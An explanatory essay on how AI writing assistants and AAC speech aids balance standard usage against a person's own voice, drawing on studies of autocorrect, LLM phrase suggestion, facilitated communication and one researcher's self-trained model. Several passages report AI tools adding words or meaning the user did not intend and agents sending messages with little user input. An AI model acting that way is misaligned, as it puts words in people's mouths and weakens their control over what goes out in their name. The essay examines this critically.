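# Whose voice should come out when an AI writes or speaks for someone

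## What it means for an AI to speak for someone

AI-mediated communication is communication in which a computer system alters, writes or speaks a message on a person's behalf. Examples include the spelling corrector on a phone, a chatbot that tidies a cover letter, and the speech device of someone who cannot talk. The builders of such a system have to decide how closely its output should follow standard usage, and how much of the person's own wording, manner and meaning it should keep.

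"Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" is a common sentence in Indian business English. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives "Please complete the task & respond promptly" as the version that AI writing assistants return.

The new version is clearer for some readers. A reader in Toronto who has never seen "do the needful" may be confused by it, and may take "revert" to mean going back to an earlier state. What the new version loses is harder for that reader to see. In Indian English, as Navneet and colleagues explain, "kindly" conveys respect across a difference in rank, and "do the needful" is a working idiom of obligation within a hierarchy, not broken English. The idiom also leaves the recipient to judge what the situation requires, whereas "complete the task" implies that someone has already set a task. "Respond promptly" can sound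 like an order. A junior clerk who wrote the original to a director may end up sending something ruder than she meant.

### Three things that "voice" runs together

Someone who complains that an assistant took away their voice may mean any of three things. *Conventional correctness* is how well a text follows the standard grammar, spelling and tone expected in a given setting. *Fidelity to style* is how closely it keeps the wording, rhythm and habits of the person it speaks for. *Fidelity to intent* is how closely it conveys what the person meant to say, to whom and in what tone. The clerk's message gained some correctness, at least for readers abroad, and lost nearly all of its style. It conveyed only part of the clerk's intent, because it kept the request but dropped the deference.

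Whether a phrase is correct depends on whose conventions apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) contrasts prescriptivism, the view that speakers should follow a given set of rules, with descriptivism, which only describes how people speak. Its example is "livid", which most dictionaries define as "bluish" or "pale" but most English speakers take to mean something closer to red. A program that corrects those speakers applies the dictionary's convention over theirs. Likewise, "do the needful" is correct in many Indian offices, and software that removes it replaces that convention with another.

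An *idiolect* is the language of a single person. Philosophers sometimes use the word strictly, for a language whose properties depend on nothing outside that person. Others mean a person's partial grasp of a shared language, or their pattern of deviation from it. For judging an assistant, it is enough to define an idiolect as one person's recurring pattern of language use. Millions of people use the phrase "do the needful", so the phrase alone isn't an idiolect. It becomes part of a clerk's idiolect when the clerk uses it in every message to a superior and never in a message to a friend.

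Intent is harder to pin down, because people often mean something other than what their sentences literally say. The philosopher Paul Grice identified a speaker's meaning with the effect the speaker intends to produce in an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. In his best-known example, a referee for an academic post writes only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular, and the reader infers that the candidate is weak. If the referee asked an AI assistant to make the letter more professional and it added a warm line about a promising scholar, the letter would read as a recommendation, even if the style stayed close to the referee's.

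Matching a person's style can also conflict with their intent when they want to sound unlike themselves. A tenant who texts in lowercase fragments may want her letter to the landlord's lawyer to sound formal. A whistleblower has a stronger reason to avoid her usual style, because *authorship attribution*, the identification of a writer from features of the text, relies on the habits that a faithful assistant would keep. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) treats the value of a recognisable voice as dependent on context, because such a voice can support authenticity and accountability, while a less traceable text may protect privacy. Fidelity to style therefore matters only as far as the person wants it.

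Measurements can also separate style from meaning, up to a point. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three commercial language models rewrite 300 personal stories and scored each rewrite for similarity of meaning to its original. The average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Yet all three models shifted all 13 chosen markers of style in the same direction, for instance by using longer words and fewer first-person pronouns and contractions. The high similarity scores show that the rewrites stayed on topic, but they are weaker evidence about intent, since such a score barely distinguishes deferring to a director from instructing one.

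### How much the machine supplies

At a minimum, a machine that speaks for someone supplies only the sound. *Augmentative and alternative communication* (AAC) covers the tools and methods of people who cannot rely on natural speech. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's reference page, *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, lists manual signs and letter boards alongside speech-generating devices. AAC is augmentative when it supplements a person's speech and alternative when it replaces speech that is absent or not functional. *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, by Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues, puts AAC users at 0.5 to 1.5% of the population.

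A traditional speech-generating device speaks exactly the words its user enters, but entering them can be slow. Some users select letters with their eyes, or with a single switch triggered by a muscle twitch or a puff of air. They often write fewer than 10 words a minute, and the average is closer to 5, according to Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*. By the time a sentence is ready, the conversation has usually moved on, which is a strong reason to let the machine supply more of the words.

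The next step up is *correcting*, where the person writes everything and the software changes what looks like a mistake. Even this can go badly wrong. One of the nine AAC users Beneteau and colleagues interviewed said that autocorrect in her speech app "sometimes inserts words that don't make sense", and her listeners then hear nonsense from a voice they already find strange.

*Suggesting* comes next. The software offers to finish a word or proposes the next one, and the person accepts or keeps typing. Some AAC systems expand abbreviations, so a user types the first letter of each word and the software proposes the whole sentence. Gaines and Vertanen note that word predictions can slow writers down or speed them up, depending on how and when the interface displays them.

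In *rewriting*, the person supplies a complete text and gets a different one back. Gmail's rewriting tool long offered fixed options such as Polish, Formalize and Shorten, none of which makes a draft sound more like the person who wrote it. Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced that users could now type their own instructions. People also often ask chatbots to work on existing text. A Harvard summary of a study of ChatGPT use reports that writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and that about two-thirds of those were requests to edit, critique or summarise something.

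In *drafting*, the person types a short prompt and the machine writes the message, which the person may then revise (*post-editing*). By May 2026, Gmail could draft emails to match the tone and style of a user's earlier ones, with details from the user's files (Google, 2026). Fortune (2026) cites a company figure that 70% of the enterprise users who tried the drafting tool accepted its suggestion. This shows that the drafts were useful, but not that they sounded like their senders, because people accept a serviceable email for many reasons.

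The last is *replying unasked*, where the person supplies little beyond a standing permission. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, describes agents that find the relevant information, write an email and send it. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warns against letting the software send anything without the user's approval. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, expects a new stock excuse: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." The concern here is *agency*, a person's control over what goes out in their name, and when. The head of the video-call company Zoom has talked of sending a digital version of himself to meetings. AAC users have reason to see the same prospect differently. After major speeches, people have asked John, another of the interviewees, how the machine knew what to say. He fears that AI "will either produce something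 we would not say" or strengthen the belief that AAC users do not express their own thoughts.

This order is based on the machine's share of the words, but the risk to the speaker does not always rise with that share. A corrector that changes "now" to "not" can reverse a message, while a long draft may be exactly right if its sender reads it through and agrees with every line.

### The weight of the prior

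The way software trades a person's input against common usage is easiest to see in autocorrect, because engineers wrote the trade-off down as a formula. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a program that treats what someone typed as a distorted copy of what they intended, and looks for the intended words w that are most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(input | w) × P(w). The first factor, the *likelihood*, is the probability that a person who meant w would produce this input. The second, the *prior*, is how probable w is before taking into account what this person typed. The prior comes from a *language model*, a system that learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to word sequences and can also generate text.

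A good prior helps the program choose the word the writer meant. In the textbook's worked example, someone has typed "acress" in the phrase "a stellar and versatile acress whose". When the prior is only each word's overall frequency, "across" narrowly beats "actress", 2.8 to 2.7. A language model that takes the neighbouring words into account gives "versatile actress whose" more than a hundred times the probability of "versatile across whose", so the program correctly chooses "actress".

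The same mechanism does damage when the writer's words are correct but rare. Names are the usual victims. Engineers therefore often require a correction to beat the original by a set margin before the program makes the change. They can also weight one of the factors, which gives the rule its general form:

choose the words w that maximise P(input | w) × P(w)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) sets the weight of the prior. At λ = 1, the rule is plain Bayes. As λ falls towards 0, common usage counts for less and the input for more. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the weight is used because the two probabilities may not be on comparable scales, and because engineers may have grounds to trust one more than the other. Lascarides notes in *Spelling correction* that versions of this approach are also used in machine translation and speech recognition. Engineers must choose the same kind of weight for decoders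 that turn brain signals into speech.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk types "Kindly do the needful" and the program considers two readings.

| Candidate | Likelihood | General prior | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kindly do the needful" | 0.9 | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "Please do what is needed" | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The input favours her own phrase by 900 to 1, and the prior favours the standard phrase by 10,000 to 1. At full weight (λ = 1), the prior outweighs the input and the program replaces her phrase with the standard one. At λ = 0.5, the prior's advantage shrinks to its square root, 100 to 1, and the program keeps her phrase. The switch happens at a λ of about 0.74.

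The system can also keep her phrase with λ at 1 if the prior reflects this clerk's own writing, say 10⁻⁵ for her phrase and 10⁻⁶ for the standard one. Her phrase then scores 9 × 10⁻⁶ and the standard one 1 × 10⁻⁹. A phone does a crude version of this when it adds names from the owner's address book to its dictionary, or learns a word because the owner rejected a correction.

The two remedies fail in different ways. A low λ preserves slips as well as habits, so the clerk keeps both "needful" and "recieve". A personal prior can separate habits from slips, but it requires a lot of her past writing and pulls her back towards her usual manner when she wants a different one. The choice of λ also depends on a judgment about what counts as an error. Engineers tune it on test examples with known right answers, and if "do the needful" counts as an error in those examples, tuning will favour a λ that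 removes it.

Chatbots do not compute this rule. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a chatbot generates text piece by piece, each time computing the probability of the next piece from the prompt and the text it has produced so far. The user's draft is part of the prompt. There is no separate likelihood and no λ to set, so the formula only illustrates the trade-off.

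The picture is still fairly good, though. An instruction to keep the author's voice acts rather like a modest cut in λ. In van Nuenen's experiment, it shrank the stylistic shifts by 32% and left their direction unchanged. Navneet and colleagues tested five small open models on Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and found that a similar instruction reduced the loss of regional expressions by 29%.

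A strong shared prior also makes different people's texts more alike when many people write through it, an effect called *homogenization*. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a mild form: without information about the writer's style, suggestions drifted towards the same professional talk of enthusiasm, alignment and impact. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) shows mathematically that this can happen even when the AI has no flaw. In its model, the AI starts from the preferences of the whole population and updates on whatever a user tells it. Telling it more takes effort, so each user weighs that effort against a less faithful result. People with common tastes accept the default, which nearly fits them. Those with very unusual tastes do the work themselves. The users in between get the output furthest from what they wanted, because the default misrepresents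 them but not badly enough to make writing alone worth the effort.

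## Phrase suggestions for people who talk through a device

People speak English at 120 to 185 words a minute. Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), in *What I Think about When I Type about Talking*, put AAC users who type with one finger, a mouse or their eyes at 8 to 10 words a minute, and those who step through the letters with a switch at about 1.7. The University of Maryland's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* gives 12 to 18 for standard devices. At these rates, a twelve-word reply that takes a speaking person about five seconds takes an AAC user between 40 seconds and seven minutes.

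Conversation partners rarely wait that long. According to research that Waller and colleagues cite, a half-second pause disrupts the conversation, and silence becomes awkward after three seconds.

A device that offers a finished sentence is therefore worth having even when the sentence isn't quite what the user would have said. Suppose a friend asks a woman who types 8 words a minute what she thought of a film. She wants to say "It dragged, but I cried at the end, annoyingly", which would take her over a minute to type. The device offers "It was a little slow, but the ending was very moving", which takes one selection. The suggestion is true and polite, and she will often take it even though nobody who knows her would guess it was hers.

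Rejecting a suggestion takes effort too. The user has to look away from the keyboard, read the options, judge them and find her place again, even if none of them fits. Most devices also make it hard to change a word or two in a stored sentence, so users either speak it as it stands because it is good enough or retype the whole thing. Waller and colleagues note that many users give up on suggestions altogether because they know that plain typing works.

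Correcting a machine's default takes AAC users more effort than it takes almost anyone else. If the model by Castro, Gao and Martin is right, AAC users will therefore accept suggestions that match their preferences less closely than speaking people with the same tastes would accept.

### What AAC users accepted and what they refused

*The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first studies of large language models in this setting. Twelve AAC users aged 25 to 74 tried a prototype with three shortcuts. One extended a short reply to fit the conversation, another answered questions about the user's life from a background paragraph the user had written, and the third turned a few words into a request for help. For each, the model produced four sentences to choose from.

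When the conversation partner asked "Hey, how is it going?" and the user typed "OK", the prototype offered "It's going pretty OK", "I'm doing well, thanks", "I'm pretty good" and "Not bad, how are you". Only the first keeps the user's lukewarm answer. The second is a generic reply.

Most participants usually found the suggestions very or extremely useful, and they expected them to save time and physical and mental effort. They especially liked the suggested requests for help, which they could use for daily tasks and medical matters. This makes sense, since someone who needs a door opened cares mainly about getting it opened.

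Their complaints were about conversations in which wording expresses personality. Borgula (2023), in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, reports that participants found some replies too formal for the situation and felt that the tool could strip out their personality. Sometimes none of the four suggested replies fit. Participants were also wary of uploading personal information, though a model needs to know something about a user to write replies that sound like them. Valencia told Borgula that AAC users "really take pride in the authorship of their words". Because the study collected the opinions of twelve people trying a prototype, and the savings were ones they anticipated, it is better evidence of what AAC users care about than of what they would do after a year with such a device.

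Jokes were an exception. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech who has used a speech device for more than 13 years, studied how AAC users could get a funny remark in before the moment passed. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), AAC users tried several AI interfaces that gave them different amounts of control over the comment, and they often favoured the fully automatic one. The University of Maryland quotes Weinberg as explaining that a joke serves to keep the conversation going and is "not so much about the joke itself". The same person may thus want a machine to write a joke for them but not an opinion two minutes later, so no single setting for how far to trust the machine's wording would suit both.

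*Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes Speak Ease, a phone app designed to give users more control over the suggested phrases. Users enter a message by speech, typing or emojis, specify who is listening, and pick one of six moods. OpenAI's GPT-4o then proposes four versions of the message, and a synthetic copy of the user's own voice speaks the chosen one. In the paper's example, John enters that he wants pizza. With "happy" and "mom" selected, he gets "Mom, I'm so happy to eat pizza tonight!", and with "sad" and "friend", he gets a sentence that opens with "Dude" and suggests that pizza might cheer him up.

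The app's instructions forbid GPT-4o to omit or censor any of the user's words, but they don't forbid it to add words. Most of the second sentence is added, including "dude," which John may never have called anyone.

Four speech-language pathologists tried Speak Ease. No AAC users took part, so the study records only what clinicians expect. The pathologists liked hearing it speak in their own voices but doubted that the sad and angry settings conveyed those emotions. One thought that choosing a listener and a mood for each message would take "a very high-level user", and the group thought it would be more useful for messages to a doctor or teacher than for live conversation. Another said that reading through suggestions is sometimes slower than typing.

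Waller and colleagues built a prototype, GenieTalk, that suggests the user's own past sentences instead of other people's. It logs everything she speaks and shows her old sentences close to the key she is likely to press next. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", she can take the first five words and add a new ending about the cat. GenieTalk still uses an ordinary language model to predict single words, but its whole-sentence suggestions come only from what she has said before, so a user who habitually writes non-standard grammar gets that grammar back. One AAC user told Waller he would want this because his odd syntax is part of how he wishes to come across.

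Waller, who sometimes needs a device to make herself understood, has used GenieTalk on and off since 2019. "This is the first time I feel like I'm communicating with my voice," she says. She is also its designer and the only user the paper describes, so her testimony, though vivid, is limited evidence. GenieTalk also can't help her with a sentence she has never said. Weinberg has tried a language model trained on his own conversations, an approach that falls somewhere between GenieTalk and a general chatbot.

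### Voices that sound like someone else

For AAC users who cannot record their own speech, the device's synthetic voice is usually one a company chose to build. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 AAC users about these voices and interviewed six. Three quarters of the respondents rated it important (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) that their voice reflect their cultural identity. Average satisfaction with their current voice was 3.42, and ease of personalising it scored 2.71. People born outside the United States were less satisfied than those born there (2.70 against 3.58), and non-binary respondents were less satisfied than men and women (2.62 against 3.56). However, only ten respondents were born outside the United States and only eight were non-binary.

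One interviewee, a 36-year-old Black man, said his device sounded like "a white man and a robot". He added that in 31 years he had never heard a synthesizer that sounded like him.

The researchers had each interviewee describe an ideal voice to a voice generator, then answer ten questions about their background, which a tool used to write a second description. Voices generated from the second descriptions scored higher on cultural match, but the average rating for whether the voice felt like a version of the person's own rose only from 3.33 to 3.50. The 36-year-old man chose a voice because it reminded him of his late stepfather, which no question had asked about. Another interviewee, an Argentine, had used a Mexican voice named "Rodrigo" for years and made a career in radio with it. His friends wrote back "ese no sos vos" ("that's not you") when he sent them clips in a generated Argentine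 accent.

One session with six people can't settle much, and one of them admitted agreeing that her voice fitted because "I had to give you something". Still, the Rodrigo case complicates any simple idea of a faithful voice, because his friends rejected the more accurate accent, having known him through the other. The same could happen with wording. If a woman accepts a model's phrases for ten years, the people around her may come to know her as someone who talks like that, and a comparison with her older writing would then mark her present voice as false.

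### The helper who did not know she was writing

The clinicians who tried Speak Ease also worried about authorship. One recalled an app that suggests phrases based on the user's location, such as a restaurant. She said everybody thought it sounded like facilitated communication.

In facilitated communication (FC), a helper holds or steadies a disabled person's hand or arm over a keyboard or letterboard while the person supposedly spells out messages. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship* that some AI speech aids share the feature that made FC wrong. They use casuistry, a method in ethics of judging a new case by comparing it with a similar one that people have already judged. The verdict on FC is that the messages were overwhelmingly the helper's. If a language model, or someone who writes its prompts, takes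 the helper's role in a speech aid, the same objection applies.

Two simulations in ChatGPT show how easily a model could speak for someone with little or no input from them. In the first, the model receives only what the conversation partner says and replies on the user's behalf. When the partner mentions rain, the model answers that rain can be cozy but also a bit gloomy. When the partner announces a pub crawl with a quiz, the model asks whether the pubs have been chosen. The chat is passable, but the user has contributed nothing to it. In the second simulation, somebody gives the model a few facts about the user, such as a home town, a football club and a taste for Marvel comics, and the model turns them into chatty remarks. The facts may be right, or they may be what a parent or carer assumes.

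Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that every speech aid that uses a language model would become "techno-FC". They agree that a user who understands a suggestion and chooses it is in an ethically different position from one who does not know what the device is saying.

The history of facilitated communication (FC) is useful here because helpers seem to have been unaware that they were steering the typing, and shocked when they found out. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) note in *Authorship in facilitated communication* that researchers attribute the typing to small unconscious movements, perhaps like those at work in a séance. Asking the helper who wrote a message therefore could not settle the question, and researchers had to control what the helper and the person being helped each knew.

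The clearest experiment is by Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993), whose abstract appears in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. They tested the 12 most competent FC typists in an institutional autism programme, with nine helpers. A T-shaped screen let them show the typist and helper either the same picture or different ones, and the pair then typed what was in the picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the helpers' pictures. If the typist saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the pair might type "cup" but never "key". Without a helper, the typists could not do the task at all.

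A second study from 1993, by Eberlin and colleagues, followed 21 people through 20 hours of FC training. Some helpers reported new abilities in the participants during the sessions. When the researchers kept the helpers from seeing or hearing the questions, no participant showed unexpected literacy.

Studies like these leave open whether the method might work for other people, so Saloviita and colleagues tested every regular FC user in two schools in a Finnish city, 11 children who had used the method for one to three years. Based on the children's FC messages, staff considered six of them intellectually normal or superior. The school's speech therapist ran the sessions in familiar rooms. Instead of using a screen, she kept the stimulus out of the helper's sight or asked the helper to close her eyes, and she accepted approximate answers in case a child had trouble finding an exact word. The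 test did not validate FC for any of the children. Two who could already write a few words alone did worse with a helper.

Defenders of FC say that controlled tests make people anxious and create unnatural conversations. That could explain blank or muddled answers, but not why the correct answers in Wheeler's experiment always matched the helper's picture. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* stresses that the original aim was for the physical support to fade until the person typed alone. For people who reach that point, typing alone would settle whose words they are.

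Another defence of facilitated communication rests on style. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* makes this argument, as did an early study that pointed to unusual phrases and distinctive misspellings. Saloviita and colleagues answer that the facilitation process itself can produce such oddities. To show who wrote a text, one needs information that only one of the possible authors had, not just unusual phrasing.

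### Running the same test on a speech aid

Griffiths and colleagues present their ChatGPT conversations as illustrations and don't propose a test, but one could be modeled on the FC experiments.

The direct equivalent of the two pictures is to give the user a fact that the model lacks, preferably one that the context makes seem unlikely. For example, a volunteer learns that a party was cancelled, and a partner who hasn't heard asks, "How was the party?" The volunteer answers using the device and its suggestions. If the reply mentions the cancellation, that information came from the volunteer. If the reply is that the party was great fun, the model's suggestions supplied the message from the context.

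An aid could pass this test and still supply most of what it says. So the second test runs the model without the user's input. The experimenter keeps everything else the same, including the partner's words and any stored profile, generates a few hundred replies, and looks for the message that the user actually spoke. One can put a number on the result. Let m be the message, c the context and u whatever the user entered. The user's contribution in bits is then

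log₂ [ P(m | c, u) / P(m | c) ]

The user's contribution, in bits, is the number of times their input doubled the probability of the message. Suppose the user enters "OK", as in Valencia's prototype, and consider two possible messages with invented probabilities. If the input raises the probability of "I'm doing well, thanks" from one in ten to two in ten, the user contributed one bit. If it raises the probability of "It's going pretty OK" from one in a thousand to one in four, the user contributed about eight. If the device offers four ready-made replies before the user has typed anything, choosing among them can add at most two bits, however long the replies are.

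A low score can be misleading because people answer "How are you?" predictably with or without a machine's help. AAC users may be even more predictable, since they often reply in one or two words to save time. The fair comparison is with what the same person types unaided in the same situations. The number of bits someone supplies is also a poor guide to how much their choice matters. For example, a patient who says yes to a surgeon supplies one bit but makes the entire decision.

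A third check would therefore look at refusals. The device would occasionally offer only replies that the volunteer knows to be false, and the experimenter would count how often the volunteer accepts one. A volunteer who reliably rejects false replies is exercising control when accepting true ones, even if the model wrote them all. If the volunteer accepts false replies, they are either in the position that worried Griffiths and colleagues or tired. The experimenter could distinguish these explanations by repeating the trial early in the day.

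A speech aid has one advantage over a human helper because its software can log exactly what the user entered and which options it displayed, while nobody could log the pressure of a helper's hand on the user's wrist. The log would also be a complete record of the user's private conversations, so the user should own it.

### Whose authorship people question

Many AAC users have reason to dislike this discussion. In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) distinguish actual inauthenticity, where a model produces something the user did not mean, from listeners' presumption that the words are inauthentic. Zisk uses AAC, and Niemeijer heads AssistiveWare, which makes AAC apps. They point out that errors in AI output affect everyone but do more damage to speakers whom listeners already partly disbelieve.

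This is a double standard, because an office worker who sends a draft written by Gmail does not have to prove that he meant it, while an AAC user who accepts a suggestion to save four minutes of eye movements may have to. The comparison with facilitated communication (FC) is also unfair to people who type independently, whose authorship was never in doubt. The Association for Behavior Analysis' *Statement on Facilitated Communication* (1995), which called FC discredited, explicitly distinguished it from the independent use of letterboards and keyboards.

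Weinberg and colleagues ran into both of the problems Zisk and Niemeijer describe. Their survey paid five dollars and drew 692 responses. Many seemed to come from people who did not use AAC, and some were AI-written, fluent and on topic but without details from lived experience. After screening, the researchers asked the remaining 82 respondents for evidence, such as a photograph of their device, and ended up with 53. Genuine AAC users had to prove they used AAC before their answers counted, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have turned some of them away.

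It seems right to test the software rather than the speaker. A manufacturer can recruit paid volunteers and publish the results before it sells the aid. A clinic or court that made each user pass a blinded trial before listening to them would be repeating an old insult. Courts are still the hard case. One clinician in Xu's study described a client who asked for vocabulary about a legal incident. Another said the profession would not supply words for a situation of abuse, for fear of leading the person. A language model that completes sentences could also lead the person unless someone builds in a safeguard.

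The other reply to Griffiths and colleagues is that no one speaks entirely alone. Friends finish each other's sentences. Beneteau and colleagues found that AAC users also prepare a great deal in advance. One interviewee has a pre-scripted button for when a meeting moves to a decision, and another rehearses each phrase and adjusts its timing "so they see me as a professional". According to Waller and colleagues, some AAC users prefer a skilled human partner to any device and accept that the partner will occasionally get them wrong. Researchers call this joint building of meaning co-construction.

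Griffiths and colleagues accept this and build on it, but add that the participants should share an understanding of where the meaning comes from. When a friend guesses the end of a sentence, everyone hears the guess, and the speaker can shake his head. When a model expands "OK" into "I'm doing well, thanks", the partner hears only the result, in the user's voice, and has no reason to check. That difference looks decisive, but it can be fixed. A device could show the partner what the user typed, or mark an expanded reply on a screen. Some users would reasonably object that this invites the suspicion they are trying to escape.

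The reply is weaker for children. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a child who is still learning language through a device may not have a finished thought to put into words, and needs time and conversation to work out what she thinks. They describe a therapist and a child talking over a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, and the child selects "nervous". The therapist asks who the story is about and points at the device, and the child selects "me", then "Mom". This is slow, but the child chooses every word of her answers. A model could have turned "nervous" into a fluent paragraph at once, but the child cannot yet read, so she could not have checked it. A literate adult could read the paragraph and reject it, which is why Zisk and Niemeijer say that expert users should decide the trade-off for themselves.

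## A model trained on one man's own conversations

If a general model's suggestions sound like nobody in particular, an obvious remedy is to train a model on the person it will speak for. Tobias Weinberg, the Cornell Tech researcher who studied jokes and synthetic voices, tried this on himself. He grew up in Argentina and lost his speech at fifteen, according to the voice study. He mixes English and Spanish freely, sometimes within a sentence. In conversation he mostly types in large letters on his phone and shows the other person the screen instead of using a synthetic voice, so that his facial expressions can convey the tone.

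*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Valencia and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in three phases. Weinberg logged his conversations for seven months, the team trained a language model on the log, and he used the model every day for three months while keeping a diary. Researchers call this kind of study an autoethnography because the data come from the author's own life.

### Talking for the record

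Between November 2024 and May 2025, Weinberg typed everything he said face to face into an app that imitated the iPhone's Notes app, which he had used until then. It stored only his side of each conversation. By the end it held 19,764 messages, which averaged 8.5 words and ranged from drink orders on a plane to a 377-word update for a lab meeting.

Within two weeks he noticed that he was talking differently. He swore less, avoided gossip with the doorman and held back dark jokes. He had not decided to do any of this, and he compares it to the way people watch their language around children. With close friends he sometimes dropped a word or a joke because he thought, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." Once, when he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to the old Notes app to keep the complaint out of the log.

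Other disabled people also hold things back from AI systems, for somewhat different reasons. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chatbots. Six found a chatbot easier to tell than a person, mostly because it wouldn't judge them. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the data, and disclosed less than they would to someone they trusted. One used ChatGPT without an account so that it could never build a picture of them to evaluate.

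Weinberg had another reason to be careful about what he logged. The model would use it to suggest what he should say next, so a crude joke he had made to one friend might appear on his screen in front of someone else.

*Aging Up AAC* (2024), which studied speech apps for autistic adults, recommends an obvious way to pause data collection or delete sentences. It suggests that users may accept worse predictions on sensitive subjects if someone explains the tradeoff. Weinberg paused collection himself by going back to the Notes app. This protected him, but each time he did it, the log missed some of how he talks.

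### From a log to a model

Weinberg then took out messages that he did not want to disclose, partly because the training would take place on OpenAI's servers. An automatic filter for offensive language removed another 269, including one in which he protested, in coarser words, that something he had written was not just nonsense. He also did not trust a model to judge when a curse or a dark joke would be well received, so he chose not to delegate those to it.

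That defence is reasonable for the messages Weinberg knowingly withheld, since nobody shows everyone their whole self, and a ghostwriter who leaves the swearing to the client has not falsified anything. It does not cover the jokes he never made because he felt watched, which nobody can count and which he cannot restore by changing a filter. Weinberg and colleagues point out that self-censorship falls hardest on humour, attitude and shifts between styles, where a generic model most needs personal data. The model therefore learned from a *selected self*, the part of him that he was willing to put on record.

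Fine-tuning needs pairs of an input and a desired output. The team made them by splitting each message at every gap between words. "Hello, how are you?" gives three examples: "hello," followed by "how are you?", "hello, how" followed by "are you?", and "hello, how are" followed by "you?". The model learns from these pairs to finish a message from any point. Every example also included the same instruction to use only his vocabulary, tone and phrasing and to add no new ideas.

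This method gives long messages far more weight than short ones. An eight-word message yields seven examples with 28 words to predict in total. The 377-word lab update, if it survived the filtering, yields 376 examples with nearly 71,000 words to predict, about as many as 2,500 ordinary eight-word messages. That may be one reason the finished model was so good at explaining his research.

The team tried five models, from small ones that could run on a phone to larger ones that needed a server. Weinberg chose between them by how much they sounded like him, not by accuracy. He had them complete openings such as "hello, I'm" and "my research is" several times, and voted for the completions closest to what he would write. Google's Gemma lost coherence after fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama gave generic answers. In the end he preferred OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to a model from Cohere because it sounded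 more like him in both languages.

He is surely the best judge of what he would say, though people can be wrong about how they sound. Both of those openings also sound like a man introducing himself at a conference, so a model could do well on them and still be very bad at imitating how he talks in a bar.

The fine-tuning cost about $120. By the end, the model's first guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) was right 81.2% of the time on the training messages. It did far worse, as measured by *loss*, on messages the team had held back for checking.

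The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It was 1.087 on the training messages and 4.889 on the held-back ones, or typical probabilities of about 34% and 0.8%. A gap that wide suggests *overfitting*, meaning the model had memorised much of its training text and learned less that applied to new text. The team wanted some overfitting to capture his quirks. The cutting method encouraged it, since the last word of a ten-word message appears in nine examples.

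Part of the gap comes from habits the model failed to learn. The rest is unavoidable, because someone who has typed "hello, how" could continue in several ways, and no model can predict a choice the speaker has not yet made.

### Three months of suggestions

From June to August 2025, Weinberg used the model on his phone as he talked. When he pressed the space bar after a word, a continuation appeared as ghost text after the cursor. He could tap any word in it to accept everything up to that point, or keep typing to dismiss it.

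He accepted a suggestion 153 times while writing 6,564 messages, and 114 of those times he kept every word. Weinberg and colleagues see the 114 as a sign of strong alignment between the model's output and his intent. But that figure covers only suggestions he had already decided to use, and he rejected far more. During two hours at an airport, late for a flight, he typed 134 words and rejected all 130 suggestions. The accepted suggestions averaged 7.5 words, so the model supplied roughly 1,150 words in three months, or about 2% of what he said if his messages were as long as they had been during the logging.

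Weinberg and colleagues infer from the 7.5-word average that the model sped him up. But reading suggestions, including the many he rejected, also takes time, so the average alone cannot establish a gain. Weinberg also has good use of his hands, so he probably had less time to save than AAC users who type with their eyes or a switch.

Some of the 153 were impressive. When he met two old classmates from Argentina, the model offered "che boludo", a greeting that is affectionate between friends there and rude to a stranger. When he explained his work to a Venezuelan he had just met, he began "Mi research es" and the model continued "en human computer interaction". He typed 11 of the message's 26 words, and it mixed the languages as he would have. When a labmate asked him what a knish was, the model offered a definition containing "basically" and "stuff", two words he often uses when he explains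 things.

One of the model's best matches was a word that never appeared in his training messages. He was in an empanada shop describing how well done a pizza crust was, and the model suggested "doradito", which he says is exactly how young Argentines, himself included, would put it. GPT-4.1-mini had learned the word in its original training, and the fine-tuning presumably made Argentine Spanish more likely. So a model can reproduce someone's way of speaking partly by imitating a group they belong to, as long as they talk like that group.

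He also said more than he had intended when using the model. While he was describing a study to someone, it added that the researchers "later analyzed the themes in the responses". This was correct, and he kept it. The model was supposed to save him time, but on the subway, with no signal, he waited until the next station to reply because he knew the model would explain his research well when the phone reconnected.

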